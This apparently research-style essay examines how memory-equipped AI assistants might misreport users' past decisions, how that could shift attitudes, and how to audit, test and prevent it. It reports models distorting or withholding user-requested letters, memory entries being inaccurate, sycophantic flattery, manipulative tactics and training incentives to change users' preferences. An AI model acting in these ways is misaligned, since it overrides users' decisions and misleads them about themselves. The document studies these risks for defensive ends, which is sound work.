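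The assumption that users will keep believing the reports as readily as before could be wrong in either direction. A user might grow suspicious, or might find each report easier to accept because their attitude has already moved closer to it. The content of the reports also limits the shift, since a report that someone mildly favoured moving abroad gives them no reason to favour it strongly. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people settle somewhere between their memory of an opinion and the false version. In the first experiment, the software moved answers by roughly 48 points, so the shift of 12.8 closed about 27% of the distance. If each report closes 27% of the remaining distance, weekly reports level off at 17 points instead of 20. The correction is much larger for daily reports, reducing the simple formula's implausible 94 points to 35.

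All of this assumes that the errors lean the same way. If each report is equally likely to lean in either direction, the average shift across users is zero, but individual users' values still shift. At the first experiment's rates, they would typically be about 14 points from where they started just after a report and 5 points just before the next. If 70% of the errors lean towards going abroad and 30% towards staying, the average shift is 40% of what it would be if they all leaned the same way, or about 8 points just after each report and 3 just before the next.

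### How an error could confirm itself

In the model, false reports occur independently, but one error could also produce evidence that seems to support it. For example, the assistant wrongly tells the user "you were leaning towards going", and the user doesn't correct it and takes the recruiter's call. When the user later mentions the call, the assistant notes that they are talking to recruiters about jobs abroad. This note is true, but it makes the earlier false one look right, both to the assistant and to a user who checks the memory summary.

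Two equations in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) can describe this loop. The Google DeepMind researchers wanted to know whether personal assistants could stop people's values from adapting as society changes. At each step in their model, the user's values move a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's record, and the record moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's values.

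If nothing else influences the user, the user's value and the assistant's record of it meet in between, and the user has moved α / (α + λ) of the original distance. Suppose the user's interest in living abroad is 20 out of 100 and the record wrongly puts it at 80. With α and λ both at 0.1, the default in the simulations, both end up at 50. If the assistant learns four times as fast as it influences, both end up at 32. In either case the record is now accurate, so comparing it with the user's current interest would reveal no error.

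Tomašev and colleagues also let users in their model learn from experience and from the people around them, which weakens the loop. If a user's circumstances stay the same, even a weak influence from experience eventually returns both the user's values and the assistant's record of them to where the user's values would have been anyway. If circumstances keep changing, the user's values lag behind, and at the default settings they lag twice as far as they would without the assistant's influence. Yet the gap between the user's values and the record depends only on how fast circumstances change and how fast the assistant learns, so an assistant that strongly influences its user looks just as accurate as one that has no influence.

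The model also contains what the researchers call trust traps. Its users rely on an assistant as long as the record matches them, even when neither matches the world. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape by hiding a mismatch. These effects follow from the model's assumptions, and nobody has yet observed them in real users.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a related mistake, in which a user and an assistant each count an echo of their own view as new evidence. For example, a user might remark that moving abroad sounds exciting, hear the assistant repeat this weeks later, and take it as independent confirmation. In the paper's model, each side gives the other's view a weight, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own evidence. With one user and one assistant, the feedback loop amplifies itself only if the product of the two weights is more than 1. With 100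 users who share an assistant that learns from all of them, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

A private loop is therefore harder to start than a collective one. If the assistant gives the user's word a weight of 1, the loop can start only if the user trusts the assistant's account more than their own. Hardly anyone would do that for a decision they remember well, but some might for an evening they have half forgotten.

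The loop doesn't always depend on the user believing a false report. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes an experiment in which 360 people played an investor who had backed a start-up, changed their mind, and asked an AI assistant for a letter cancelling the investment. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended it. Three quarters of those 60 sent the letter, including 11 people who still said they wanted to cancel. If an assistant then recorded a suspension, the record would correctly describe what such a user did but misstate what they had decided. The scenario was fictional and the assistant's replies were scripted, so people may have read less carefully than they would with their own money.

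### What could make errors lean one way

Records go out of date, so they tend to favour old choices. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tested memory systems and found that they relied on an expired preference in 26% to 51% of cases.

Models can also keep to an earlier position when a new instruction conflicts with it. Yang had six models spend ten rounds discussing a manager's decision to remove an employee, Alex. The manager then asked for a letter that went against the position the models had reached, either offering Alex the job back or closing the role for good. The models withheld the letter in 73 of 270 runs. When five of them received the same requests with no earlier conversation, they wrote all 130 letters.

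The models differed in how strongly they favoured the earlier decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote only 4 of 45 letters, whichever way the manager had changed course. Kimi K2.6 wrote 14 of 15 letters closing the role but only 12 of 30 offering Alex the job back, so it seems to have been biased against Alex as well as towards the earlier decision. In another test, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies stated that decision faithfully, while 36 turned it into a pause or delay. Someone reading those 36 emails later would conclude that the founder still meant to go public.

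A model's leanings can influence people even when it recommends nothing. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas and complete a questionnaire based on Schwartz's values. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the rest read a fixed AI-written text about the same dilemma. The researchers told the models not to advocate any value or settle the question. Compared with the readers, people who talked to any of the three models gave more weight to personal interests over social ones (*d* between 0.37 and 0.51), mostly because they rated achievement and power more highly.

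The conversations took almost four minutes longer than the reading, which may explain part of the difference. Still, three companies' models moved people in nearly the same direction. Nobody has checked whether models also stress personal advancement when they summarise what a user wanted. If they do, their mistakes would lean toward it for millions of people at once.

Training is another way that false reports could add up to a change in values. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that developers usually train AI systems as if people's preferences were fixed. The researchers' model includes the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change and which determines how the person judges those actions.

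In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who does not want to see them. The first time it does, Bob disapproves and the system loses 100 points. But seeing the theory turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so the system gains 100 points for each one it shows him after that. Over three or more steps, a system that maximises the total of Bob's approval at each step will convert him. This requires no intent to manipulate him, because changing Bob is a way to get a higher score.

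A misreport could serve the same purpose. If users are happier with advice that seems to match what they always wanted, training on their approval could reward an assistant for saying that its advice matches, whether or not it does. No study has shown that training produces misreports this way, but Carroll and colleagues regard flattery by language models as a known example of the same incentive.

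Changing whose approval counts does not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits influence people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be useful. Four of these objectives apply easily to the job offer.

| Whose judgement counts | What the objective could reward |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Changing the user, if later satisfaction outweighs early annoyance |
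| The user at the end | Turning the user into someone who is pleased with whatever happened |
| The user at the start | Holding the user to their original wish to stay, even after a genuine change of mind |
| Every version of the user, who must all prefer the action to doing nothing | Often, doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human ratings most resembles the second row, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

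An assistant that seeks approval can also turn a random error into a consistent one. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a chatbot that tries only to confirm whatever the user has just said. Even with no view to promote, it can lead a perfectly rational user to near certainty about something false. Similarly, if a user half-heartedly agrees with a misreport, an agreeable assistant could build on that agreement. Such errors might still cancel out across many users, but each user would keep being pushed in the same direction. Memory may strengthen this tendency. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), models gave in to users' stored beliefs in about 38% to 45% of tests, compared with 19% when they had no memory.

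Commercial interest is the easiest to understand of the reasons false reports might lean in one direction. A company that earns a commission when users relocate gains if its assistant overstates their interest in moving, even if nobody planned the overstatement. Carroll and colleagues warn that economic pressures will often conflict with users' well-being, but their paper is theoretical and offers no evidence that companies distort users' records.

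### When a changed attitude is a changed value

A steady shift of 20 points in someone's attitude to working abroad would amount to a new value only if it also lasted without further false reports, affected choices that the assistant never misreported, and remained after the person had reflected on it.

Requiring a change in values to persist excludes many effects. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, participants' answers about their values shifted after ten minutes with a chatbot, but the difference between them and the readers had disappeared by the next task a few minutes later. People's values may be stable even when the weight they give them changes from moment to moment. Rahman and colleagues also cite a 30-minute intervention whose effect on values was still detectable after four weeks, but interventions of that kind ask people to think about particular values, which a misreport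 about a job does not do.

The effects of a single false report have rarely spread to other attitudes. A change in values would more plausibly come from misreports about many different decisions, all of which made the user look more adventurous than they were. Someone who infers their character from their past choices might explain one adventurous decision by the salary, but after ten they might conclude that they are adventurous. The model above doesn't cover this, because it follows only one attitude. Strandberg and colleagues name values as a subject for future work, and say that little is known about how false feedback on moral principles affects later behaviour.

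Reflection distinguishes a value from a habit or a mistake. A user who takes the recruiter's call only because they think they nearly left last time may lose interest when they learn that they had firmly declined. If they still want to leave, and can explain why in terms of the life they hope to lead, the wish has become their own in at least one sense.

Such a change is unlikely, partly because people tend to correct false reports about opinions they hold firmly, and values are usually more like firm opinions than like a passing view on school funding. Strandberg and colleagues also cite a study in which people's party affiliation stayed the same over almost four decades, despite all the campaigning and news coverage they must have seen.

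Other people also remember the user's past choices. A partner who was there when the user turned the job down, or a friend who has heard them complain about flying for years, will keep treating them as the person they were. In the simulations by Tomašev and colleagues, contact with others cancels out some of the random variation in people's values. Contact would help less if everyone's assistant made the same errors, because the friends' values would have drifted too.

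The effect of each false report fades, which limits how much the effects can add up, and the eight-week trial of covert argument is a reason not to assume that small influences accumulate in ordinary use. Concern is most justified for someone who has no settled view, has few people to talk to, and consults an assistant every day about the same part of their life.

### Whether such a change would be bad

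Strandberg and colleagues are encouraged that a brief intervention can lead people to find reasons for the other side's position, and they ask why anyone should want opinions so fixed that they would notice every false report. Many people would also welcome some changes in themselves. If an assistant falsely tells a timid user that they almost went abroad, the user might become a little braver and never regret it.

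Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. Teachers and therapists change what people want, and so does any tool that makes some actions easier than others. For Kanwal and Tran, the question is which changes are acceptable. They propose several limits, including that people should endorse the outcome afterwards, that the system should not change them too much or too fast, and that it should not add to factual errors in the beliefs their preferences depend on.

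A user's later approval is a weak defence of an influence that produced that approval. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant soothes her worries instead, and she ends up content with fast food. Alice approves at the end, but she would have been horrified at the start. Similarly, a user would probably be glad of the change whether false reports had made them adventurous or cautious. If so, their approval is no reason to prefer one outcome to the other.

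The limit on factual errors leads to a firmer answer, because a misreport breaks it whatever the outcome. The misreport creates a false belief about the user's own past that they may then reason from. Encouragement, or a true reminder of a time they took a risk, could have made the timid user braver and still let them judge for themselves whether the reason was a good one. The researchers in the political experiments told participants the truth at the end, a safeguard that users lack.

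## How the effect could be measured in real assistants

Researchers would need to measure both how often and in which direction an assistant misreports its users' choices, and how a misreport affects the person who reads it, because neither can be inferred from the other. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) made a similar distinction when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. In conversations about public policy, the model used manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers told it to, and in 8.8% when they only gave it a hidden goal. But the number of people it persuaded did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

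### Auditing what an assistant says

An audit would compare each statement an assistant makes about a past choice with the conversation in which the user made that choice. One group of raters would judge what the user decided from the original conversation alone, and another group would do so from the later statement alone. Comparing their answers would catch statements that mislead without being strictly false. For example, most people who read "you were leaning towards going" would probably guess that the user wanted to go.

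To measure direction, the auditor needs a scale, such as how adventurous a choice is. A decision scores +1 if the user took the adventurous option, −1 if they turned it down and 0 if they left it open. The signed error of a statement is the score the assistant reported minus the true score. Over *n* statements,

error rate = number of statements with a non-zero error / *n*

average signed error = sum of the signed errors / *n*

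The table scores two imaginary assistants on the same ten decisions.

| Adventurous option | What the user decided | Assistant A's error | Assistant B's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job abroad | No | +2 | +2 |
| Sabbatical | Yes | −2 | 0 |
| Motorcycle | No | +2 | 0 |
| Shares in a start-up | Yes | −2 | 0 |
| Solo trek | No | 0 | +2 |
| Diving course | Yes | −2 | 0 |
| Move to an island | No | +2 | 0 |
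| Improv class | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Parachute jump | No | 0 | 0 |
| Blind date | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| **Error rate** | | **60%** | **20%** |
| **Average signed error** | | **0** | **+0.4** |

Assistant A is much less accurate than Assistant B, but its errors cancel out. Assistant B makes only two mistakes, and both make the user look more adventurous.

The average signed error also depends on how often the user refuses. Suppose a user turned down eight of ten adventurous options, and an assistant reverses one decision in five at random. On average it reports 1.6 refusals as acceptances and 0.4 acceptances as refusals, so the average signed error is +0.24. These errors could still make the user more adventurous, even though the assistant has no bias towards adventure. To distinguish bias from random error, auditors should also report separate error rates for refusals and acceptances. Assistant A reverses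 three of the five refusals and three of the five acceptances, while Assistant B reverses two refusals and no acceptances.

Ten decisions are far too few for a real audit, because two random errors would point the same way half the time. If an auditor found 50 errors and 35 of them leaned towards adventure, chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. The auditor would have to check about 1,250 statements to find 50 errors if the assistant misreported 4% of choices.

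Errors that cancel out on one scale may all go in the same direction on another. The auditor should therefore choose several scales in advance, such as whether errors favour the user's earlier preference, the option they discussed longest, or the option that earns the company money.

Another useful measure is whether errors favour what the assistant suggested. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses matching conversation histories written for simulated users. In one version the assistant suggests a standing arrangement, such as declining all sales pitches, and the user accepts. In another the user ignores the suggestion, and in a third the assistant never makes it. With four existing memory systems, models took the suggested action 9 to 38 percentage points more often when the user had ignored the suggestion than when the assistant had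 never made it. Two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, also stored some of the ignored suggestions, and recorded 86% to 100% of these as confirmed information or facts about the user.

This benchmark tests what assistants do, but its matching histories could also be used to test what assistants tell users about past decisions. HaluMem partly does this, although its users are also simulated and its scores do not measure the direction of errors.

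### Obtaining real conversations

Auditing real assistants requires users' conversations, which researchers can get without a company's cooperation. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) asked people to request their own data from OpenAI under the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, and donate it. They recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and paid them up to $12 each. Everyone had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT and 90 days of activity. They donated 825,000 exchanges in total, covering an average of almost two years per person.

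These files suit an audit because they can contain both the conversation in which someone made a decision and the assistant's later remarks about it. In a survey, 67% of the donors said they used ChatGPT for daily life and decision support. Much of the material also predates the study, so people had no reason to behave differently for researchers.

The 80 users whose memories Dash and colleagues examined came from this group. Their study is the closest existing work to the audit described here, but it checked stored notes rather than replies and did not measure the direction of the errors. It does suggest that a model could do much of the rating. Dash and colleagues report that two of them checked 50 of GPT-4o's judgements and agreed with the model about 94% of the time.

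People who donate conversations may differ from those who don't. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 people who donated their Character.AI conversations were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and told them more about themselves. The researchers adjusted for such differences statistically, but adjustment can't reliably remove differences that nobody measured.

A transcript also can't show what a user decided after closing the chat. Auditors should therefore also ask donors about their recent decisions, before the donors forget them.

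### A randomised experiment

To find out how a misreport affects people, researchers would have to choose at random who receives one. In the experiment proposed here, participants use an assistant with memory to make several minor decisions, such as which evening course to take. They then rate the options from 0 to 100 in a survey on a separate website, so that the assistant can't store or repeat their answers. A month later, the assistant brings up one of the decisions, such as turning down a pottery course, in an ordinary conversation.

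| Group | What the assistant says |
|---|---|
| Accurate reminder | "You decided against the pottery course." |
| False reminder | "You were leaning towards the pottery course." |
| Mention only | "There's a pottery course near you." |
| No reminder | Nothing about pottery |

The most useful comparison is between the false reminder and the mere mention, because both bring pottery to mind but only the false reminder tells participants that they wanted to do it. Comparing the accurate reminder with no reminder would show whether hearing about a real choice strengthens it, as it did for a while in the Singapore face experiment. Comparing the false and accurate reminders would measure the full effect of the error, including the loss of any such strengthening.

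Participants would rate the options again after a day, a week and three months. Longer gaps are practical. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants received invitations to a follow-up survey a median of 4.5 to 10 months after their conversations. One group then decided how much of a new £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Participants in the reminder experiment could similarly choose between vouchers for two courses, which would give them a reason to pick the course they wanted instead of the one that made them look consistent.

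The surveys should include choices that the assistant never mentioned, to test whether the effect spreads. Some should be related to pottery, such as whether to take a drawing class, and others unrelated, such as how to invest savings. A questionnaire on Schwartz's values would test for a broader change.

A later experiment should repeat the false reminders to test for a change in values. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) draws on a study in which 110 people talked weekly to a chatbot with memory for four weeks. A similar study could vary how many of the reminders were false. The experiment should also cover several countries, because Akbulut and colleagues found that results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

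### Participants who notice

The main analysis should use the all-trials estimate, which also counts people who corrected the assistant or skimmed past the reminder. Some participants will notice that the reminder is false, and excluding them could distort the results. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn that researchers often introduce this kind of distortion by removing or sorting people according to something the treatment could have affected. Only people who received a false reminder can notice one, so researchers would have no way to remove similar people from the other groups.

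Researchers should also try to survey people who have stopped using the assistant. In the second political experiment, Strandberg lost 32 of 264 participants because they missed the follow-up or the equipment failed. Losses like these could bias the result if a false reminder made people more likely to drop out.

The average shift across all participants can be used to estimate roughly how much the reminder affected people who accepted it. If half the participants accepted it and it had no effect on the rest, an average shift of 4.6 points would mean an average of 9.2 points among those who accepted it. But a false reminder may also influence people who reject it, as the second political experiment suggested.

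Asking people whether they noticed anything could affect the results. A participant who hears "Did the assistant get anything wrong?" on the first day may go back and check. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, analyse a related trade-off. Questions asked before a treatment can change how people react to it, while the treatment can change the answers to questions asked afterwards.

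Researchers could give every group a button for correcting the assistant and record who uses it. Some people notice errors without correcting them, so after the final survey, researchers should also ask participants whether they noticed any. They should follow the order used in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* by first asking an open question, then explaining the deception, and only then asking participants to tell true reminders from false ones in a list.

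After three months, however, many people will have forgotten what they noticed. Researchers could instead ask a random fifth of each group on the first day and leave these people out of the later comparisons. Leaving them out would not bias the results, because they were chosen at random.

### How many people it would take

The number of people needed in each group depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, and the standard deviation of the change in people's ratings, σ:

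*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance test, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the first political experiment, 4.6 points of the shift remained after a week. If σ is 20 points, which is roughly what the precision of that experiment implies, then

*n* = 2 × 7.84 × 400 / 21.16 ≈ 296

The experiment would therefore need about 300 people per group, or 1,200 altogether. If a quarter of participants dropped out before the last survey, the researchers would have to start with 1,600.

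A difference of 4.6 points may be optimistic for a remark made in passing, and halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed.

| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 4.6 points | About 300 |
| 2.3 points | About 1,200 |
| 0.7 points (0.034 standard deviations, as in the eight-week trial of covert argument) | About 13,600 |

Researchers could use fewer people by giving each person an accurate reminder of one decision and a false reminder of another. The first political experiment measured the shift fairly precisely with only 140 participants because it compared altered and unaltered answers from the same people. But this design is a poor test of whether the effect spreads, because a false reminder about one decision might also influence the ratings used for comparison.

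### Why ordinary usage data mislead

Companies that run assistants could search the many conversations they already have for users whose decisions the assistant had misreported, and check whether these users later changed their minds more often than others. The comparison would be biased, because an assistant is probably more likely to misreport the decisions of people who were wavering, and those people are more likely to change their minds anyway.

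Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant has 1,000 wavering users and 1,000 firm ones, and that its misreports have no effect at all.

| | Wavering users | Firm users |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions misreported | 10% | 2% |
| Users who later change their minds | 30% | 5% |

The assistant misreports the decisions of 100 wavering users and 20 firm ones. Of these 120 users, 31 (26%) change their minds, compared with 17% of everyone else. A company might conclude that the misreports caused the difference, even though they had no effect.

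A change in what a user values can also cause the misreporting. For example, a user who is becoming interested in living abroad will talk about it more, and the assistant may then overstate that interest in its notes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) explains the underlying difficulty, which is that past interactions with one system do not directly show what a person would have preferred if they had used a different system from the start.

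Simulated users can solve part of this problem. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) describes programs that first copied a real person's viewing history. Some then continued to copy that person, while others followed a fixed rule, such as clicking the top recommendation. The difference between the two groups showed how much the recommendations contributed, apart from the person's own choices. Researchers could give two copies of an assistant the same history, add a correct note to one and a false note to the other, and compare their replies. This would measure the note's effect on the assistant but not on users' preferences, because simulated users have none.

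Users sometimes say in conversation that their beliefs have changed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) counts such cases, for example when a user tells the assistant that it has convinced them of something false. But someone who has accepted a misreport thinks they wanted the misreported option all along, so they are unaware of any change to report.

Measuring how far a user's preferences have moved requires a record of the original preferences, made before the misreport and kept outside the assistant. Comparing the assistant's notes with what the user wants now won't reveal the change, because the two agree once the user has adopted the preferences in the false record.

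### Deceiving people about themselves

Participants can't consent to a specific false reminder without learning that it is false. They can agree in advance to a study that may give them inaccurate information, with a full explanation afterward. The decisions would also have to be minor. Akbulut and colleagues argue that researchers cannot justify causing real harm, and they used invented investment funds and food supplements in their study. For the same reason, researchers shouldn't falsely tell someone that they wanted to accept a job abroad, so experiments can test the more serious cases only indirectly.

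Researchers normally debrief participants at the end of a study by explaining any deception, but this does not always undo its effect. In Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, researchers told students that they had done well or badly at an unfamiliar task, using results fixed in advance. The students' false impressions of themselves could survive a thorough explanation that the results were fixed. When the researchers also explained how such impressions can persist, that was generally enough to remove them.

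Beliefs about events in one's own past can be easier to correct. *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) followed 123 people whom researchers had told they got lost in a shopping centre as children. Before the debriefing, 52% believed it, compared with about 7% afterwards and 8% three days later. Some memories may remain after the belief has gone. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, doctored videos made people think they had performed actions they hadn't, and debriefing removed the false beliefs more completely than the false memories.

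False political claims have proved harder to correct. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, showed people misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines. Vaccine hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher than in a comparison group, and still 8.4 points higher among people who had read a standard debriefing. In later experiments, having participants read a detailed correction and confirm that they had seen false information worked much better than a standard debriefing. The researchers did not test how long the improvement lasted.

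None of these studies shows whether debriefing restores a preference, and in Nakamura and Kawabata's experiment participants' extra liking for a face persisted after the explanation. Researchers running the reminder experiment should therefore collect ratings again after the debriefing. They should compare these with ratings from people who received no false reminder, rather than with each participant's original ratings, because tastes may have changed for other reasons in the meantime.

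Clayton and colleagues recommend debriefing people as early as possible, which conflicts with waiting three months for the last survey. As a compromise, researchers could wait one week and then debrief a random half of the people who received false reminders. The three-month survey would then show how long the effect lasts without debriefing and whether debriefing removes it. Each half would need enough participants for its own comparison.

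Privacy and misuse are further concerns. The UK AI Security Institute did not allow most of the transcripts from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* to be shared, partly because transcripts labelled with their effects could help train more persuasive models. Data on which false reminders changed people's minds would carry a similar risk.

Researchers could avoid deceiving anyone by studying errors that assistants make on their own. With users' permission, they could look for wrong notes, correct a random half immediately and the rest a month later, and compare how the two groups' preferences changed. Because the split would again be random, wavering users would not distort the comparison. This would still leave known errors in place for a month, so researchers should immediately correct any wrong note about health, money or another serious matter.

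If 4% of notes were wrong, finding 300 wrong notes for each group would also require checking about 15,000, more than seven times as many as Dash and colleagues examined. Even 300 per group might not be enough, because many of the wrong notes would never come up in a reply during that month.

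## How false reports of past choices could be prevented

Developers can fix wrong notes before anyone runs an experiment on reminders, because users want an accurate assistant anyway. Researchers have already tested some ways of improving the notes. The evidence for most measures that change how an assistant mentions a past decision, or that help users correct the assistant, comes from the psychology experiments and from what users say they want.

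### Better records

An assistant could store the user's own words with a date. The note "3 March: 'I was tempted to go, but I'm staying'" records both the temptation and the decision, whereas the summary "User is considering a job abroad" omits the decision. Tests have found that memory systems often drop qualifications and miss changes of mind, which suggests that quotations could help, but the tests don't show how much. The system would also have to choose a quotation that includes the decision, because an accurate quotation from when the user was tempted to go would be misleading on its own.

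The record should also separate what users decided from what the system infers about them. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) proposes marking which entries are the user's statements and which are the system's interpretations, and distinguishing temporary states from recurring preferences. For example, "turned down the job" would be marked as a statement and "drawn to living abroad" as an interpretation. This is a design proposal, but the research on targeted advertising gives it some support. In that research, labels that described people's character influenced more than just their interest in one product.

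Assistants could let old notes expire. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a user of an AI companion describes asking for something iced to cool down, and the companion repeating its old advice against cold drinks. Some software already has the features needed for expiry. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), which examined the code of twelve AI companions, describes diary entries saved in dated files and low-scoring memories moved to an archive. But expiry could make a record worse if the decision to stay disappeared before the note about the attractive salary, so notes about passing inclinations should expire first.

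Users could also keep some subjects out of the assistant's memory. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) collected 179 cases in which people wanted an AI to forget something they had told it, and sorted them into 15 categories. The paper's tool, FENCE, lets users choose in advance which categories to keep out of memory. The assistant can use the information in the current conversation, but it saves nothing from that conversation unless the user makes an exception. Fifteen people who tried FENCE described it as more usable and trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards. If an assistant has no notes about a decision, it has less to misreport, but it also can't accurately remind the user what they chose.

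### Testing a memory before keeping it

ConMem, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, tries to predict what effect a memory will have before storing it. For a proposed note such as "User wants to work abroad", it writes three requests the user might make later. The note should help with one, such as a request for career advice, and make no difference to another, such as a request for a pasta recipe. The third changes the person, the time or the circumstances, such as a question about a friend's plan to emigrate.

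A model answers each request twice, once with the note and once without it. A judge that sees the original conversation but not the note picks the better answer. A separate check determines whether the note caused the difference and whether its effect was useful, unnecessary or risky. ConMem then adds or subtracts points.

| Request | Useful effect | Unnecessary effect | Risky effect |
|---|---|---|---|
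| Note should help | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Note should not matter | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Person, time or circumstances have changed | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

ConMem stores the note if the average is positive and rejects it if the average is negative. If the average is zero, another model decides. Suppose the note improves the career advice (+1) and does not change the recipe (0), but makes the assistant treat the friend's plan as the user's own (−1.5). The average is about −0.17, so ConMem rejects the note.

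Zhang and colleagues tested ConMem and four other methods on their 1,079 memories. Users had wanted an assistant to keep 779 of them but not the other 300.

| Method | Wanted memories kept | Unwanted memories rejected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing everything | 100% | 0% | 72% |
| A-MAC | 91% | 13% | 69% |
| A-MEM | 89% | 12% | 67% |
| MemoryBank | 66% | 70% | 67% |
| SAGE | 34% | 59% | 41% |
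| ConMem | 89% | 39% | 75% |

ConMem had the best overall score, but it was only three points better than storing everything. It would reduce the share of stored memories that are unwanted from 28% to 21%, and the share that are false from 10% to about 5%. MemoryBank would reduce the unwanted share further, to 15%, but would lose a third of the memories that users wanted. Losing a memory is often harmless because the assistant can ask again, but it is harmful if the decision to stay is lost and the note about the salary is kept.

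ConMem rejected 57% of the false memories and 59% of the outdated ones, but only 38% of those based on too much inference and 17% of the incomplete ones. The note about the job offer is incomplete, so ConMem would probably keep it, although the test included only 18 incomplete memories. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the overall score to 78%.

The results might not hold in real conversations, because a language model wrote the test conversations to fit what users had said about each memory. ConMem also needs at least 14 model calls for every memory it considers, and it was not designed to catch misreports. To check for them, developers could add a request such as "What did I decide about the job?" and compare the answer with the conversation.

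A correct record doesn't guarantee a good reply either. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models memories of a user's beliefs and asked them questions that called for an objective answer. The typical model deferred to the stored beliefs in 97% of cases. The researchers searched for cases likely to cause this failure, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

### A safer reminder

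When the user mentions feeling restless at work, the assistant could replace "You were leaning towards going" with this:

> In March you considered a job offer abroad. Near the end of that chat you wrote, "I was tempted to go, but I'm staying." Did you stick with that?

The reminder gives the decision in the user's own words and includes when they wrote them. It could also link to the chat so the user can check the context. It ends with a question because the user may have changed their mind since the chat. If the notes don't include a decision, the assistant could say, "We talked about a job offer abroad in March. What did you decide?"

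Asking the user about a past choice before describing it also lets them answer from memory before the assistant's version can influence them. If the answer conflicts with the record, the assistant can show the original words. The user may also misremember, so the assistant shouldn't simply overwrite the old note with the new answer.

These changes follow from experiments on memory, which suggest that people find it harder to accept a false account of their choice when they can compare it with what they said. One participant in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) wanted something similar, an assistant that would indicate when a stored fact was shaping its answer, and why. But the features people ask for in an interview may not help them notice errors.

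Users might also catch more false reports if the assistant admitted uncertainty, since participants corrected false reports more often when the experimenter seemed incompetent. That effect soon faded, so users would probably learn to ignore a warning attached to every reply. A specific statement such as "I don't have a record of your final decision" is more useful than a general one that AI can make mistakes, because the user then knows what to check.

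### Whether users check and correct memories

Memory settings already let users inspect and delete an assistant's notes, but many users may never look. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought it lasted for only one conversation, so they would have had no reason to look for old notes. One had turned memory on and "never opened the management interface". Another, whose assistant kept returning to an outdated requirement for some code, gave up and started over.

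The participants still asked for notice when a new memory replaced an old one, a warning when two memories conflicted, and a way to correct mistakes. Most participants were students or recent graduates, and the study did not measure how often people check their saved memories. It does show that a settings page is a weak safeguard for someone who doesn't know what the assistant stores.

Automatic storage makes checking harder. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that 95% of 7,051 ChatGPT memory updates happened without a direct request, although OpenAI told users on its help page at the time, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". Dash and colleagues found much the same in a smaller set.

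Zhang, Ma and colleagues suggest that assistants should let users approve, edit or reject each new memory before it takes effect, and should treat their own inferences as guesses to confirm. They did not test this, and a user who had to approve every memory might soon stop reading them. Asking only about important decisions would be more practical.

Assistants could show a correction button next to each reminder, because that is when users are most likely to notice an error. A correction should apply everywhere the assistant stores the information. The assistant should also avoid asking questions such as "Why did you want to go?" until the user has confirmed the record, because giving reasons for a false answer probably increases its effect. These suggestions are inferences, which the audits and randomised experiments described earlier could test.

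### What these measures cost

The safer reminder is longer, at 29 words compared with five for the misleading one. A user who wants help with a bad week at work may not want to read an old quotation first, and frequent questions about past decisions would be tiresome. Short reminders are probably fine for minor choices, such as which restaurant the user booked.

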